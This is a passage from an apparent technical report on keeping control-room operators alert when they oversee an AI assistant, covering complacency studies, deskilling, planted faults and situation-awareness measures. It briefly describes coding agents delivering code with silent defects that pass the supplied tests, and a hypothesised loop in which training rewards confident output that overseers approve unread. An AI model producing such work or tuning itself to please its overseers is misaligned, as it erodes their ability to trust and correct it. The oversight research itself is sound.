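A redesigned summary helps only if the operator compares it with something else they know. Misuse is usually unintentional, and the main protection against it is the operator's own understanding of the process, which can give them a reason to doubt a particular output when it appears.

### How awareness reduces misuse

Suppose the assistant in the example control room reports that pressure in one segment is falling because demand is rising. The operator has been following that segment, knows it is a mild Sunday morning, and expects demand to stay flat, so the operator checks the flow readings. Until the cause is clear, the operator relies less on the assistant for that segment but keeps using it for the others.

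The operator may also recognise conditions that the assistant was not built for. If a crew is pushing a cleaning device through the pipe, the pressure will change in ways that were rare in the assistant's training data. An operator who knows about both the crew and the training data can disregard the assistant's explanations until the crew finishes.

An operator without such a picture can judge the assistant only by its past record. Suppose the assistant explains 1,000 pressure changes a year and gets 980 right. An operator who knows only that figure has no reason to question one explanation more than another. But suppose a flow meter was not working during 20 of those changes, and the assistant got 6 of them wrong. An operator who knows when a meter is out can check those 20 explanations and find 6 of the year's 20 errors, with 2% of the effort of checking everything.

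Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites research showing that people can make up for a system's limited reliability by watching it more closely when it is likely to perform poorly. People who believe their awareness is poor also tend to act cautiously and look for more information. Both habits depend on the operator knowing that something is wrong.

A mismatch between the operator's judgment and the assistant's is a reason to check, but not yet a reason to overrule the assistant. Suppose the operator alone would misjudge 7% of situations and the assistant 2%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Then only the assistant is right in about 6.9% of situations, and only the operator is right in about 1.9%. When the two disagree, the assistant is right nearly four times in five, so an operator who always overruled it would introduce more errors than they corrected. To settle a disagreement,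 the operator needs a third source, such as the flow meters or a call to the field crew. Gaube and colleagues also consider the risks that overseers introduce by intervening, and their most demanding form of oversight requires people to correct wrong outputs while trusting the AI where it works well.

### Complacency in the laboratory and the cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. The team had described the method in a 1992 technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues). Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three jobs. They kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. The computer missed some faults,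 and participants had ten seconds to catch each one. The researchers had told them the computer was not completely reliable.

For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant: it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between the two rates from one block to the next. The group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The gap was statistically significant from the second block to the last. When the researchers switched the computer off for the final 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

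When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people whose computer caught 14 faults did no worse than those whose computer caught 9. Within that range, consistency made people less watchful, and the level of reliability made no measurable difference. Most employers would want a consistent assistant, so they can't fix this by buying a better product.

The 1993 paper also reports that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the computer's reliability. They neglected the gauges when other work competed for their attention. This suggests that employers could improve monitoring a lot by taking other work away, but the benefit is probably smaller in real jobs than in the experiment. A fault occurred about every 40 seconds in the experiment, so nobody had time to get bored. In a control room, hours can pass without a fault, and attention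 fades even in people with nothing else to do.

Professionals can also keep relying on automation while it is failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose to let an automated aid sort letters from numbers while they did another task. Students used the aid as often after it had failed as before. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. Sorting characters is very different from flying, so the result shows only that professional experience does not protect everyone. That agrees with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which traced both problems to where people direct their attention.

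Gawron also reports Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from NASA's aviation reporting system between 1986 and 1992. The main awareness problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height. Pilots choose which incidents to report, so the counts do not measure how often each error happens, but they are consistent with the laboratory result that competing work draws people away from monitoring.

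### People overseeing AI agents

In October 2026, *Looks Fine to Me* reported how often people supervising coding agents fixed silent defects, which pass the supplied tests but break one of the requirements. Each of the 36 participants had an agent write six short programs, two of which contained a silent defect. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second.

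The researchers followed all 71 attempts from the first check to the final repair. In 65, people did some checking beyond the required tests, but only 40 included a check for a mistake that the task made likely. Thirty-five of those checks produced evidence of the defect, and people recognised it as such in 30 cases. They fixed 28 defects, two of them by other routes.

Most of the failures came from people who checked something irrelevant or too general. In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A person who understood billing could enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. An operator who knows how a leak affects the flow at each end of a pipeline segment can devise a similar test of the assistant's explanation.

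Knowledge of the work also seemed to matter more than familiarity with the tool. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers took part. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with people fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. Still, training operators in the work itself would probably help more than training them only to use the assistant.

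A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests, and 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. It would fit the older finding that people relax when a machine performs steadily.

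In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown that it happens. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, training may reward confident, simplified output, which is even easier to approve without thought. A control room can avoid this risk with little effort. If the developer of the invented pipeline's assistant retrains it on past explanations, the developer should use the causes that repair crews confirmed and ignore which explanations the operators accepted.

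### Operators cannot tell when their awareness is low

Operators need help partly because they usually can't tell when they are losing situation awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* lists several reasons for this. Operators get little feedback on their awareness, and most lapses have no consequences, so they seldom learn that they had lost track. They also don't know which information they are missing, such as an alarm that was filtered out before they saw it.

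The coding experiment found the same thing. Participants had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of 43 silent defects that they failed to fix. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants then fixed more defects, but their confidence matched their results no better than before.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, provided the researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful because some people give themselves high marks for everything. People also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed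 it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A supervisor who asks "Are you on top of things?" will usually hear yes. A better question is "Have you checked less than you normally would tonight?", though nobody has tried it in a control room. Breaks and exercises should follow a timetable because operators can't be relied on to ask for a break when they need one.

### Skill loss

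An operator's independent picture of the situation also depends on skills that fade without use. The best-known recent evidence that AI speeds up this loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

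Late in 2021, the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

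The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the number of adenomas to find, and more of them were men, which raises it. Zhou (2025), in the American College of Gastroenterology commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls differences between the two patient groups a major concern and doubts that the adjustment fully accounted for them. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. The overall detection rate was low by American standards, and there were too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately.

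The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Doctors found cancer in 6 examinations before and 8 after, too few to compare.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill, since three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose an ability. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused when they work without the AI. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen while a detection system was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the system's marker may look around less, and practice could reverse that habit faster than a real loss of skill.

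The fall in unaided detection matters more when the AI is used less often. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that gained 8.1 points with AI and lost 6.0 without it would have a net gain only if it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different clinics. It may also be too low, because some doctors in the trials' comparison arms may already have been exposed to AI, in which case part of the 8.1 points would be their own decline. An employer whose assistant runs almost all the time is far above any such threshold, but its operators will be working unaided when the assistant has failed.

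Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, says in Scientific American that researchers need to confirm the effect and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The measures below are therefore reasonable but unproven, and employers should check whether they work.

### Practising with failures

Telling operators that the assistant makes mistakes does little to prevent misuse. The participants in the 1992 experiment knew that their computer was unreliable, but the constant-reliability group still missed most of the problems that the computer failed to detect.

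Practice may work better when it shows people the errors they missed. In the coding experiment, people saw the results of their first three programs before starting the second round, where they almost doubled their success with silent defects. They checked about 91% of the time in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted in the second. The experiment had no group that went without the results, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks.

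Simulator exercises for the invented control room should follow the same pattern. The operator handles falling pressure, then sees which explanation was wrong and which reading would have exposed it. The assistant should be right in most exercises, and operators should not know in advance whether it will be. If it were wrong in every exercise, operators would learn to distrust it, which leads to disuse. Endsley also recommends refresher training whenever an AI system's abilities change, because operators otherwise keep expecting the old errors.

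Running the exercises mainly takes simulator time and cover for the console. Two half-days a year for five operators come to 40 hours, plus another 40 for their replacements. Building the exercises takes more work because someone has to collect plausible but wrong explanations. The developer's failure records are the best source for these.

### Scheduled manual periods

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular periods of work without the assistant to maintain skills, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people who switched between ten-minute periods of manual and automated work showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. However, ten minutes is too short to tell us much about the effects of months of automation.

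The colonoscopy study is more worrying because the doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of the counted examinations without the AI after it was introduced. If that fall was real, working without the assistant is not enough to prevent it. The doctors had no way to learn what they had missed when they worked unaided. Operators can learn this if the assistant keeps running during manual periods with its output hidden, and they compare their findings with its output afterwards.

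Keeping the assistant running in the background during manual practice is also necessary for safety. Suppose each of the five operators in the invented control room spends two hours a week without it, or about 500 hours a year in total. The pipeline has 400 significant events a year, so about 23 would fall within those hours, and operators who miss 7% of events when working alone would miss 1.6 of them. Aware operators working with the assistant would miss only 0.8 in the whole year, so manual practice without the assistant as backup would roughly triple the number of missed events. If the hidden assistant interrupts when the operator has not reacted to an event within, say, two minutes, the operator still gets the practice and the pipeline keeps most of the protection.

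### Planted faults

An employer can also put deliberate errors into the assistant's output to see whether operators catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

A fault planted to test operators should be a wrong explanation attached to real readings. Changing the readings could lead an operator to close a valve for no reason, or could hide a real leak behind a false one. The software should reveal the test as soon as the operator questions the explanation, and should not plant faults during a serious alarm.

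Employers would struggle to plant faults often enough to keep operators alert. In the coding experiment, participants took extra care after a visible failure, but most of that care was gone after one piece of correct work. In the 1992 experiment, the computer's reliability changed every ten minutes, and no employer could plant faults at that rate without ruining the assistant. Planted faults are more useful for showing an operator and their employer how often the operator catches a wrong explanation.

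Operators may also start to treat real errors as tests. If each operator met one planted fault every ten shifts, there would be about 73 a year across the control room, compared with 8 real events that the assistant misses. An operator who found something odd would be right to think it was probably a test. Operators must therefore finish the check every time, and they should never be able to tell a planted fault from a real one until then.

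Canaries and other ways of tracking operators' behaviour, such as timing how long they spend on each explanation, are also surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. A manager may later use the data to rank staff. Operators who know that the software counts how often they open a trend chart will open more charts, whether or not they read them. An agreement with the workforce to use the results only for training would help, if the employer keeps to it.

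### Writing down one's own view first

According to Endsley, people who see an AI's recommendation first tend to start from it and then look for information to support or reject it. As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgment before the AI shows its answer. This also leaves a record of what the person thought at the time.

Asking operators for a forecast would work better than requiring the log entries that Bainbridge warned about, because a forecast is harder to fake. In the invented control room, the operator could predict the 07:00 pressure at two stations before the 06:00 summary opens. At 07:00 the screen would show both the prediction and the reading. The operator would have to think ahead, which is the third level of situation awareness, and would get feedback that normal work seldom provides.

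If each forecast takes half a minute and the operator makes one every two hours, forecasting takes three minutes of a twelve-hour shift. Irritation is a bigger obstacle than time. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, and an operator who resents the exercise will type in the current pressure instead of making a forecast. To discourage this, the software could vary the stations and choose ones where the pressure is changing.

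The method does not suit emergencies, because an operator with a ruptured line should see everything at once. It also protects better against wrong explanations than against alarms the assistant has wrongly filtered out, since a missing alarm leaves no recommendation on the screen to prompt a second opinion. A forecast for the right station might still expose the problem.

### Jobs the assistant was not built for

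Operators sometimes misuse a reliable assistant by asking it for something outside its intended use. This usually starts after it has handled harmless requests well. For example, an operator asks for last week's pressures and then for the meaning of an alarm, and gets good answers to both. The operator later asks whether it is safe to restart a compressor. The assistant answers just as fluently, but it has never had access to the maintenance records needed to settle the question.

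Language models make this step easy to miss. People normally judge information by its source and age, and by whether anything conflicts with it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* points out that a conversational answer removes those cues and may be only partly accurate. Users also generally did not build the system, so they are unlikely to know the limits of its training.

An employer has to turn the US and Australian advice against letting language models make safety decisions into rules an operator can apply at three in the morning. For the invented assistant they might look like this:

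| Request to the assistant | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find past pressures at a station | Yes | The original readings appear beside the answer |
| List possible causes of a pressure change | Yes | The operator checks them against the flow meters |
| Draft the hand-over note | In part | The operator writes the section on what worries them, which the next operator most needs |
| Decide whether an alarm can wait until morning | No | A wrong answer could leave a leak running for hours |
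| Decide whether a compressor is safe to restart | No | The assistant has no maintenance records |

A rule against asking the assistant certain questions will not hold by itself if asking is the quickest way to get an answer. When an operator asks about a restart, the assistant should give the procedure number and the on-call engineer's phone number, and the engineer has to pick up. Operators who keep getting refusals to reasonable questions may stop using the assistant, or may ask a general chatbot on their own phones that has no information about the pipeline. The employer should review the refused questions every month or so to loosen rules that are too strict and to find out what operators need but cannot get.

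### Disuse after false alarms

The opposite error, dismissing correct warnings, also starts with the assistant's reliability. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often balance false alarms against missed faults without considering how rare the faults are. A hypothetical assistant might catch 95% of serious faults but raise about ten false flags for every true one. If the false flags lead operators to dismiss one true flag in five, they act on only 76% of the serious faults.

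A developer could set a stricter threshold that catches only 90% of the faults but cuts the false flags to about two for every true one. If operators then dismiss only one true flag in twenty, they act on about 86% of the faults, so the less sensitive assistant gives better protection. The dismissal rates are invented, and an employer would have to measure its own, but a developer that advertises only its detection rate leaves out how often operators dismiss true flags.

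Situation awareness also helps operators decide which of the assistant's flags to discount. An operator who knows that a loose connection at station 7 produces false flags in high wind can discount those and still respond to flags from station 8. Without that knowledge, the operator sees only that the assistant keeps being wrong and will distrust all its flags. Operators should therefore be able to label the cause of each dismissed flag with one tap. The employer also has to repair the connection, because operators who report the same fault for months without result will stop reporting.

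Disuse and misuse can occur in the same group. In Riley's experiments, between 35% and 50% of the students used the aid at all, depending on the workload, yet their use did not drop after it failed. The aid was sometimes no more accurate than chance, so avoiding it was often sensible, but the students do not seem to have adjusted their use to how well it was working.

### Workload and shifts

The experiments suggest that people stop monitoring mainly because of competing tasks, so the most direct measure is to remove some of those tasks. Employers are often tempted to add tasks instead, because an operator looks free to answer the phones and process work permits once an assistant has made the console quieter. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation, which in their account promotes both misuse and disuse.

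Moving permits and routine calls to a daytime office costs part of one salary. Keeping a second operator on the console at all hours costs about five salaries, because it takes five operators to cover every shift. That may be worth it for a pipeline through a city. For the invented pipeline, it would be cheaper to have a qualified supervisor take the console for fifteen minutes every two hours. This gives the lone operator their only break, and the supervisor looks at the network afresh. The supervisor needs the same training as the operators and has to keep it up to date.

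Mitchell and colleagues favour breaks, rotations and shared shifts partly because they don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time. Operators who don't notice they are tired still get a break if one is scheduled. They also recommend removing targets that reward volume. In a control room, this includes no longer praising operators for how few alarms they pass on to field crews.

### What awareness does not prevent

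Some people know they rely on a tool too much and carry on. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, held before the paper's experiment. One said of accepting the output unread, "I do not think it is an awareness problem", and blamed a lack of discipline. Others skipped checks because the work seemed unimportant. To prevent deliberate misuse, employers need clear rules and supervisors who enforce them, and better displays will change little.

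Management can also push an aware operator into misuse. An operator may suspect that the assistant has wrongly ruled out a leak, but hesitate to shut the segment because the last person who shut one unnecessarily spent a week justifying it. Several of the 12 interviewees accepted AI output mainly because they were short of time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The employer can give operators that power by letting them isolate a segment on suspicion, without prior approval or a penalty for being wrong. It will then have to accept some unnecessary interruptions to the gas supply, because operators will be reluctant to act on suspicion if managers complain about the first one.

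Situation awareness does not help against an error that the operator has no independent way to detect, such as a pressure sensor frozen at a normal value. The task analysis can identify such cases in advance if the analyst asks, for each decision, which reading the operator could use to tell that the assistant is wrong, and whether the assistant depends on the same instrument. Where there is no separate reading, the employer has to install a second sensor or an automatic shut-off, because more training would not help the operator detect the error.

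## Testing whether operators are aware enough

An employer can take all these precautions and still not know whether its operators would meet the leak requirement, so it has to test them. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 measurement tools, most supported by little evidence. Nearly all the tools are variations on a few procedures.

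### Freezing the simulation

The standard freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. An analyst first turns the task analysis into a bank of questions at each of the three levels. Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) wrote 91 questions for a flight simulation with pumps and fuel tanks in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. A perception question might ask whether a particular pump is on. A comprehension question might ask whether a tank's level is rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A projection question might ask whether the tank will fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

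The operator then works through a realistic scenario. At an unpredictable moment, the simulation stops, the screens go blank and the questions appear. An assessor compares the answers with the state of the simulation at that moment, and the scenario resumes. Moens and colleagues recommend three to five practice runs beforehand and no freeze in the first three minutes. They recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart, each with 10 to 15 questions and a two-minute limit. They advise against adding together scores from different freezes or levels.

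SAGAT samples only a few moments, and it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with a live pipeline. Operators can also lose marks for not memorising a figure even if they know exactly where to find it. The scoring is objective, but experts choose the questions, and a poor choice can make operators seem more or less aware than they are.

### Asking while the work goes on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures how quickly people answer questions while their screens stay on. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried it on 12 air traffic control instructors in a simulator. The controller's phone line rang, and once the controller picked up, a researcher read out a question, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and started a timer. A controller who knows the answer or where to look for it responds quickly.

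People can put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the method tends to sample quieter moments. A slow answer may also reflect a heavy workload rather than poor awareness. In a control room, the question itself can alert the operator to a problem. For example, an operator asked for the flow at station 7 will discover that the meter is dead, which they might otherwise not have noticed for another hour.

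### Self-ratings, eye trackers and body sensors

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, asks people to rate themselves after the exercise. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe its usual form, with ten items that people rate from 1 to 7. Three items cover the demand on attention (D): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four cover the supply of attention (S): alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The other three cover understanding (U): the amount and quality of the information, and how familiar the situation was. The score is

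SART = U − (D − S)

and can run from −14 to 46.

The formula can favour an operator who is out of the loop. Suppose one operator has had a quiet night with the pipeline assistant and gives ratings that total 4 for demand, 18 for supply and 15 for understanding. The score is 15 − (4 − 18) = 29. Another operator, who is tracking down a leak, gives 16, 20 and 14, for a score of 14 − (16 − 20) = 18. The first operator scores higher mainly because little seemed to be happening. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and that people also rate themselves higher when the exercise has gone well. Still, SART is easy to administer, and an employer can compare its scores with SAGAT scores to find operators who are confident but wrong.

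Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. This gives some evidence of what they perceive, but an operator can look at a reading without taking it in. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, only four found a significant correlation. Pupil size and heart rate also change with workload and stress.

Combining sensors works better. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, including eye trackers and electrodes that record brain activity, and froze the simulation 12 times. Their best model accounted for a little under half of the variation in total awareness scores. But they built and tested the models on data from the same people, so the result does not show that the models would work on a new operator. They say the predictions may not yet be accurate enough to use during real work.

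### Planted failures and recovery time

Assessors can also plant a failure and time the response. In a study by Durso and colleagues, people playing pilots deliberately read back instructions wrongly or failed to follow them, and observers timed how long each air traffic controller took to correct the error. None of the errors came in the first or last two minutes of a scenario or within a minute of another error.

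In a control room, the assessor would make the AI assistant hide an alarm or give a false explanation, and record when the operator notices, when they can state the cause and when they take the right action. For the leak requirement, the assessor would start timing at the 5% trigger.

The average recovery time can be within the limit even when some operators are too slow. If 16 operators need 3 minutes and 4 need 11, the average is 4.6 minutes, within the five-minute limit. But the other steps in the engineers' plan take 20 minutes, so the slow operators would isolate the segment after 31 minutes, past the 30-minute deadline. An operator who never notices has no recovery time, and the employer must count that as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.

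Recovery time doesn't show why an operator did well. Someone may close the right valve on a lucky guess, so the assessor should ask them afterwards what they thought was wrong. Recovery times can also be useful after an accident, when investigators ask how long a competent operator would have needed.

### How well the measures agree and what they predict

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) combined 243 studies, partly to find how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers had reason to expect, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of cases, real-time questions in 73% and SPAM in 64%. The 94% covers only studies that used SAGAT as Endsley prescribed. Moens and colleagues put the figure across all SAGAT studies at 85.5%. They also point out that the evidence supporting SAGAT comes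 from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which somewhat eases the concern about bias.

SART and SAGAT scores mostly disagree, as one would expect given that people judge their own awareness poorly. One exception is a study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, in which 31 people guided simulated robots around hazards and the two scores were correlated.

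Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, but how well they predict it is disputed. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so, which gave 0.46. When they averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, they got 0.29. The share of variation in performance explained falls from about 21% to about 8%.

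Endsley made the selection because not all awareness is relevant to every performance measure. That is true, but a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing which ones are significant. In a fuller analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) found an overall correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. In some settings, people with better awareness scores did no better at the task.

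A good SAGAT score therefore doesn't prove that operators will catch a leak, so an employer also needs to time their responses to failures. The timed tests show whether operators cope. If they don't, the SAGAT questions help explain why.

The study of air traffic controllers gives a reason to look at the levels separately. Controllers who were better at answering questions about the future left fewer actions undone at the end of a scenario, while those who were better at questions about the present left more. The study had only 12 participants, so this result is tentative, but Durso and colleagues suggest that a controller who concentrates too much on the present may neglect what comes next.

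### A nuclear control-room study from 2026

In March 2026, Chen, Jia and colleagues used several of these measures on the same people in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*. The 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in teams of two or three in a realistic nuclear simulator. For about 25 minutes they dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets reactor coolant leak into the plant's secondary circuit. The researchers paused the simulation twice, asking 18 questions after the diagnosis and 28 after the corrective actions. Participants wore eye trackers and skin sensors, and filled in SART at the end.

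The researchers wanted to replace the questionnaires with a model. They had used 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants to identify 11 factors that affect awareness, such as training, stress and task complexity. Their model combined these factors with the sensor data to estimate the probability that operators were adequately aware. The estimate fell from 0.778 at the start of the scenario to 0.762 at the end. Across the four stages the researchers compared, the freeze-probe scores went from 0.791 down to 0.778 and the SART scores from 0.774 down to 0.756. A separate neural network predicted SART ratings with an average error of about 14%. In the model, poor training and high stress contributed most to lost awareness.

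The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the scores hardly varied. Predicting 0.77 every time would have come slightly closer to the freeze-probe scores than the researchers' model did. They also called the model and SART statistically equivalent after finding no significant difference between them, but their test used only 14 values, too few to rule out a real difference.

The design has other limits. The researchers report freeze-probe scores for four stages but describe only two pauses, which they set in advance instead of at random. Only one of the 46 questions asked about the future (whether the reactor would shut down), so the scores barely measure projection. The study did not include an AI assistant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and that the neural network may not generalise. The questionnaire's use of "uncertain" as an answer to many questions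 is worth copying, because an operator who knows that they don't know can check, and is safer than one who is confidently wrong.

### A worked test for the pipeline

Suppose the employer in the pipeline example runs three more control rooms with the same assistant, and tests all 20 of its operators. Each operator works two scenarios of similar difficulty, one with the assistant and one without. Half use the assistant first, so that practice does not favour either condition. In both scenarios, pressure falls in one segment and the simulation freezes once. (A real test needs more freezes, but one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The operator then answers 15 questions, five per level, which gives 100 answers per level in each condition.

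| Level | Example question | Correct with the assistant | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which segment has lost the most pressure in the past ten minutes? | 90 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Comprehension | How much of the fall does known work account for? | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Projection | When will the fall reach 10% if it continues? | 52 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| All levels | | 222 of 300 (74%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |

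The operators gave 33 fewer correct answers with the assistant, and 32 of those were about the future. They could say which segment was losing gas and usually why, but they could say how long they had or who would lose supply only about half the time. An operator needs those last two answers to decide whether to close the valves now or confirm first. If the questions had offered only yes or no, a score of 52 would be about what guessing produces. The operators would still pass with an overall pass mark of 70%, and a manager might attribute the 11-point drop to the new tool and expect it to fade.

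The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the same operators had faced nine questions on perception, four on comprehension and two on projection, and had kept the same accuracy at each level, they would have scored 82%. A developer could therefore raise the average just by asking more easy questions. To prevent this, the employer should set a pass mark for each level, say 80%. These operators would then pass on perception, barely pass on comprehension and fail on projection.

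The 52 correct projection answers could also be spread across the operators in very different ways. If nearly every operator got two or three of the five right, this suggests a fault in the display, such as a summary that never mentions what will happen next. If ten operators got all five right and the other ten got two right between them, the employer should find out what the first ten do differently. The total can't distinguish these cases, so the employer has to look at each operator's score.

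For the same reason, 100 answers from 20 people are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. If they were, the margin of error around 52% would be about 10 points either way. When ten operators know nearly everything and ten know almost nothing, it is about 23 points. Asking each operator more questions measures those 20 people better but doesn't help predict how a new recruit would do. Ten of the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined had made the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same people as independent, and one with 10 participants had calculated its result as if there were 54.

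Every operator also has to pass individually, because each will be alone at the console at night. Five questions per level are too few to judge one person. Someone who knows 52% of the answers will get at least four out of five right about 21% of the time, and someone who knows 90% will fall short about 8% of the time. If operators have to get at least four out of five right in at least two of three freezes, those figures drop to about 12% and 2%, and the employer doesn't have to pool the freezes.

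Even if all 20 operators passed, the failure rate among operators like them could still be as high as 15%, by the same rule of thumb used for the assistant's misses. A perfect result alone therefore can't support the 90% success rate that plants usually claim for an alarm response.

### Choosing the scenarios

The scenarios should resemble the operator's own work. Among the seven influences on awareness that *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* compared, the type of task had the strongest association with it, so a good score on a generic simulation may not carry over to a pipeline. Three scenarios involving the assistant deserve a place in every round of tests:

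| The assistant is | What happens in the exercise | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | It filters out the first alarm of a leak | That they find the falling pressure from the live readings |
| Wrong | It blames a leak on rising demand | That they check the flow meters and reject the explanation |
| Right for the wrong reason | It says no action is needed because demand is rising; in fact a crew has taken a compressor out of service | That they know the real cause, not just that they can leave the valves alone |

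Assessors can easily overlook the last case because nothing goes wrong. An operator who agrees with the assistant gets the right outcome and would pass a test that scored only actions. An operator who reasons the same way would miss a leak the next time, so assessors have to ask operators for the cause and the evidence.

Each freeze should also include at least one question about the assistant, such as which stations it is receiving data from. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicts that awareness will become harder to measure as systems add AI and urges testers to agree on standards for individual operators now.

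Three quiet minutes before a freeze are too few for an operator's attention to drift, and that drift is what the employer most needs to know about. At least one exercise a year should therefore begin with an hour or two of uneventful monitoring and a routine second task, with the assistant working well. Only the first freeze will catch the operator off guard. The employer should record that this exercise departs from the usual spacing of freezes.

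### Retesting after an update

The employer cannot rerun the exercises for every update, so it needs to know which updates matter. Engineers can replay the past year's 400 significant events through the old and new versions and compare what each would have shown the operator. A language model may describe the same event differently from one run to the next, so they should also replay the events through the old version twice to see how much its output varies. If the new version differs from the old one by no more than that, operators can wait for their next scheduled test. If it hides an alarm that the old version showed, or gives a different cause for a serious event, the employer should repeat the exercises in which the assistant is silent or wrong before the new version goes live.

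Testing a few operators first can save time. But if five operators are tested and all pass, the failure rate among operators like them could still be as high as 45%. A test this small can reveal a change that confuses nearly everyone, but it isn't enough to approve the new version for the whole workforce.

The employer should test operators again about three months after an update, once they are used to the new version, as with each stage of the hand-over. It should also test them at least once a year, even without an update. Nobody has established the best interval, and an employer whose operators do noticeably worse at three months should test more often. Each round needs new exercises, with questions drawn at random from a large bank.

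### What to record between tests

The easiest records to collect come from the control system. For every significant event, the employer can log which version of the assistant was running, what it displayed and hid, when the readings first showed the problem and when the operator first acted on it. If operators make the two-hourly pressure forecasts, the software can track their accuracy, giving a regular measure of projection from live work.

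Operators can also be tested with short questions during a shift. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on military staff officers' screens at two set times a day. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim and Borst put a yes-or-no question beside an air traffic controller's radar display, with a countdown bar and a running tally of right and wrong answers.

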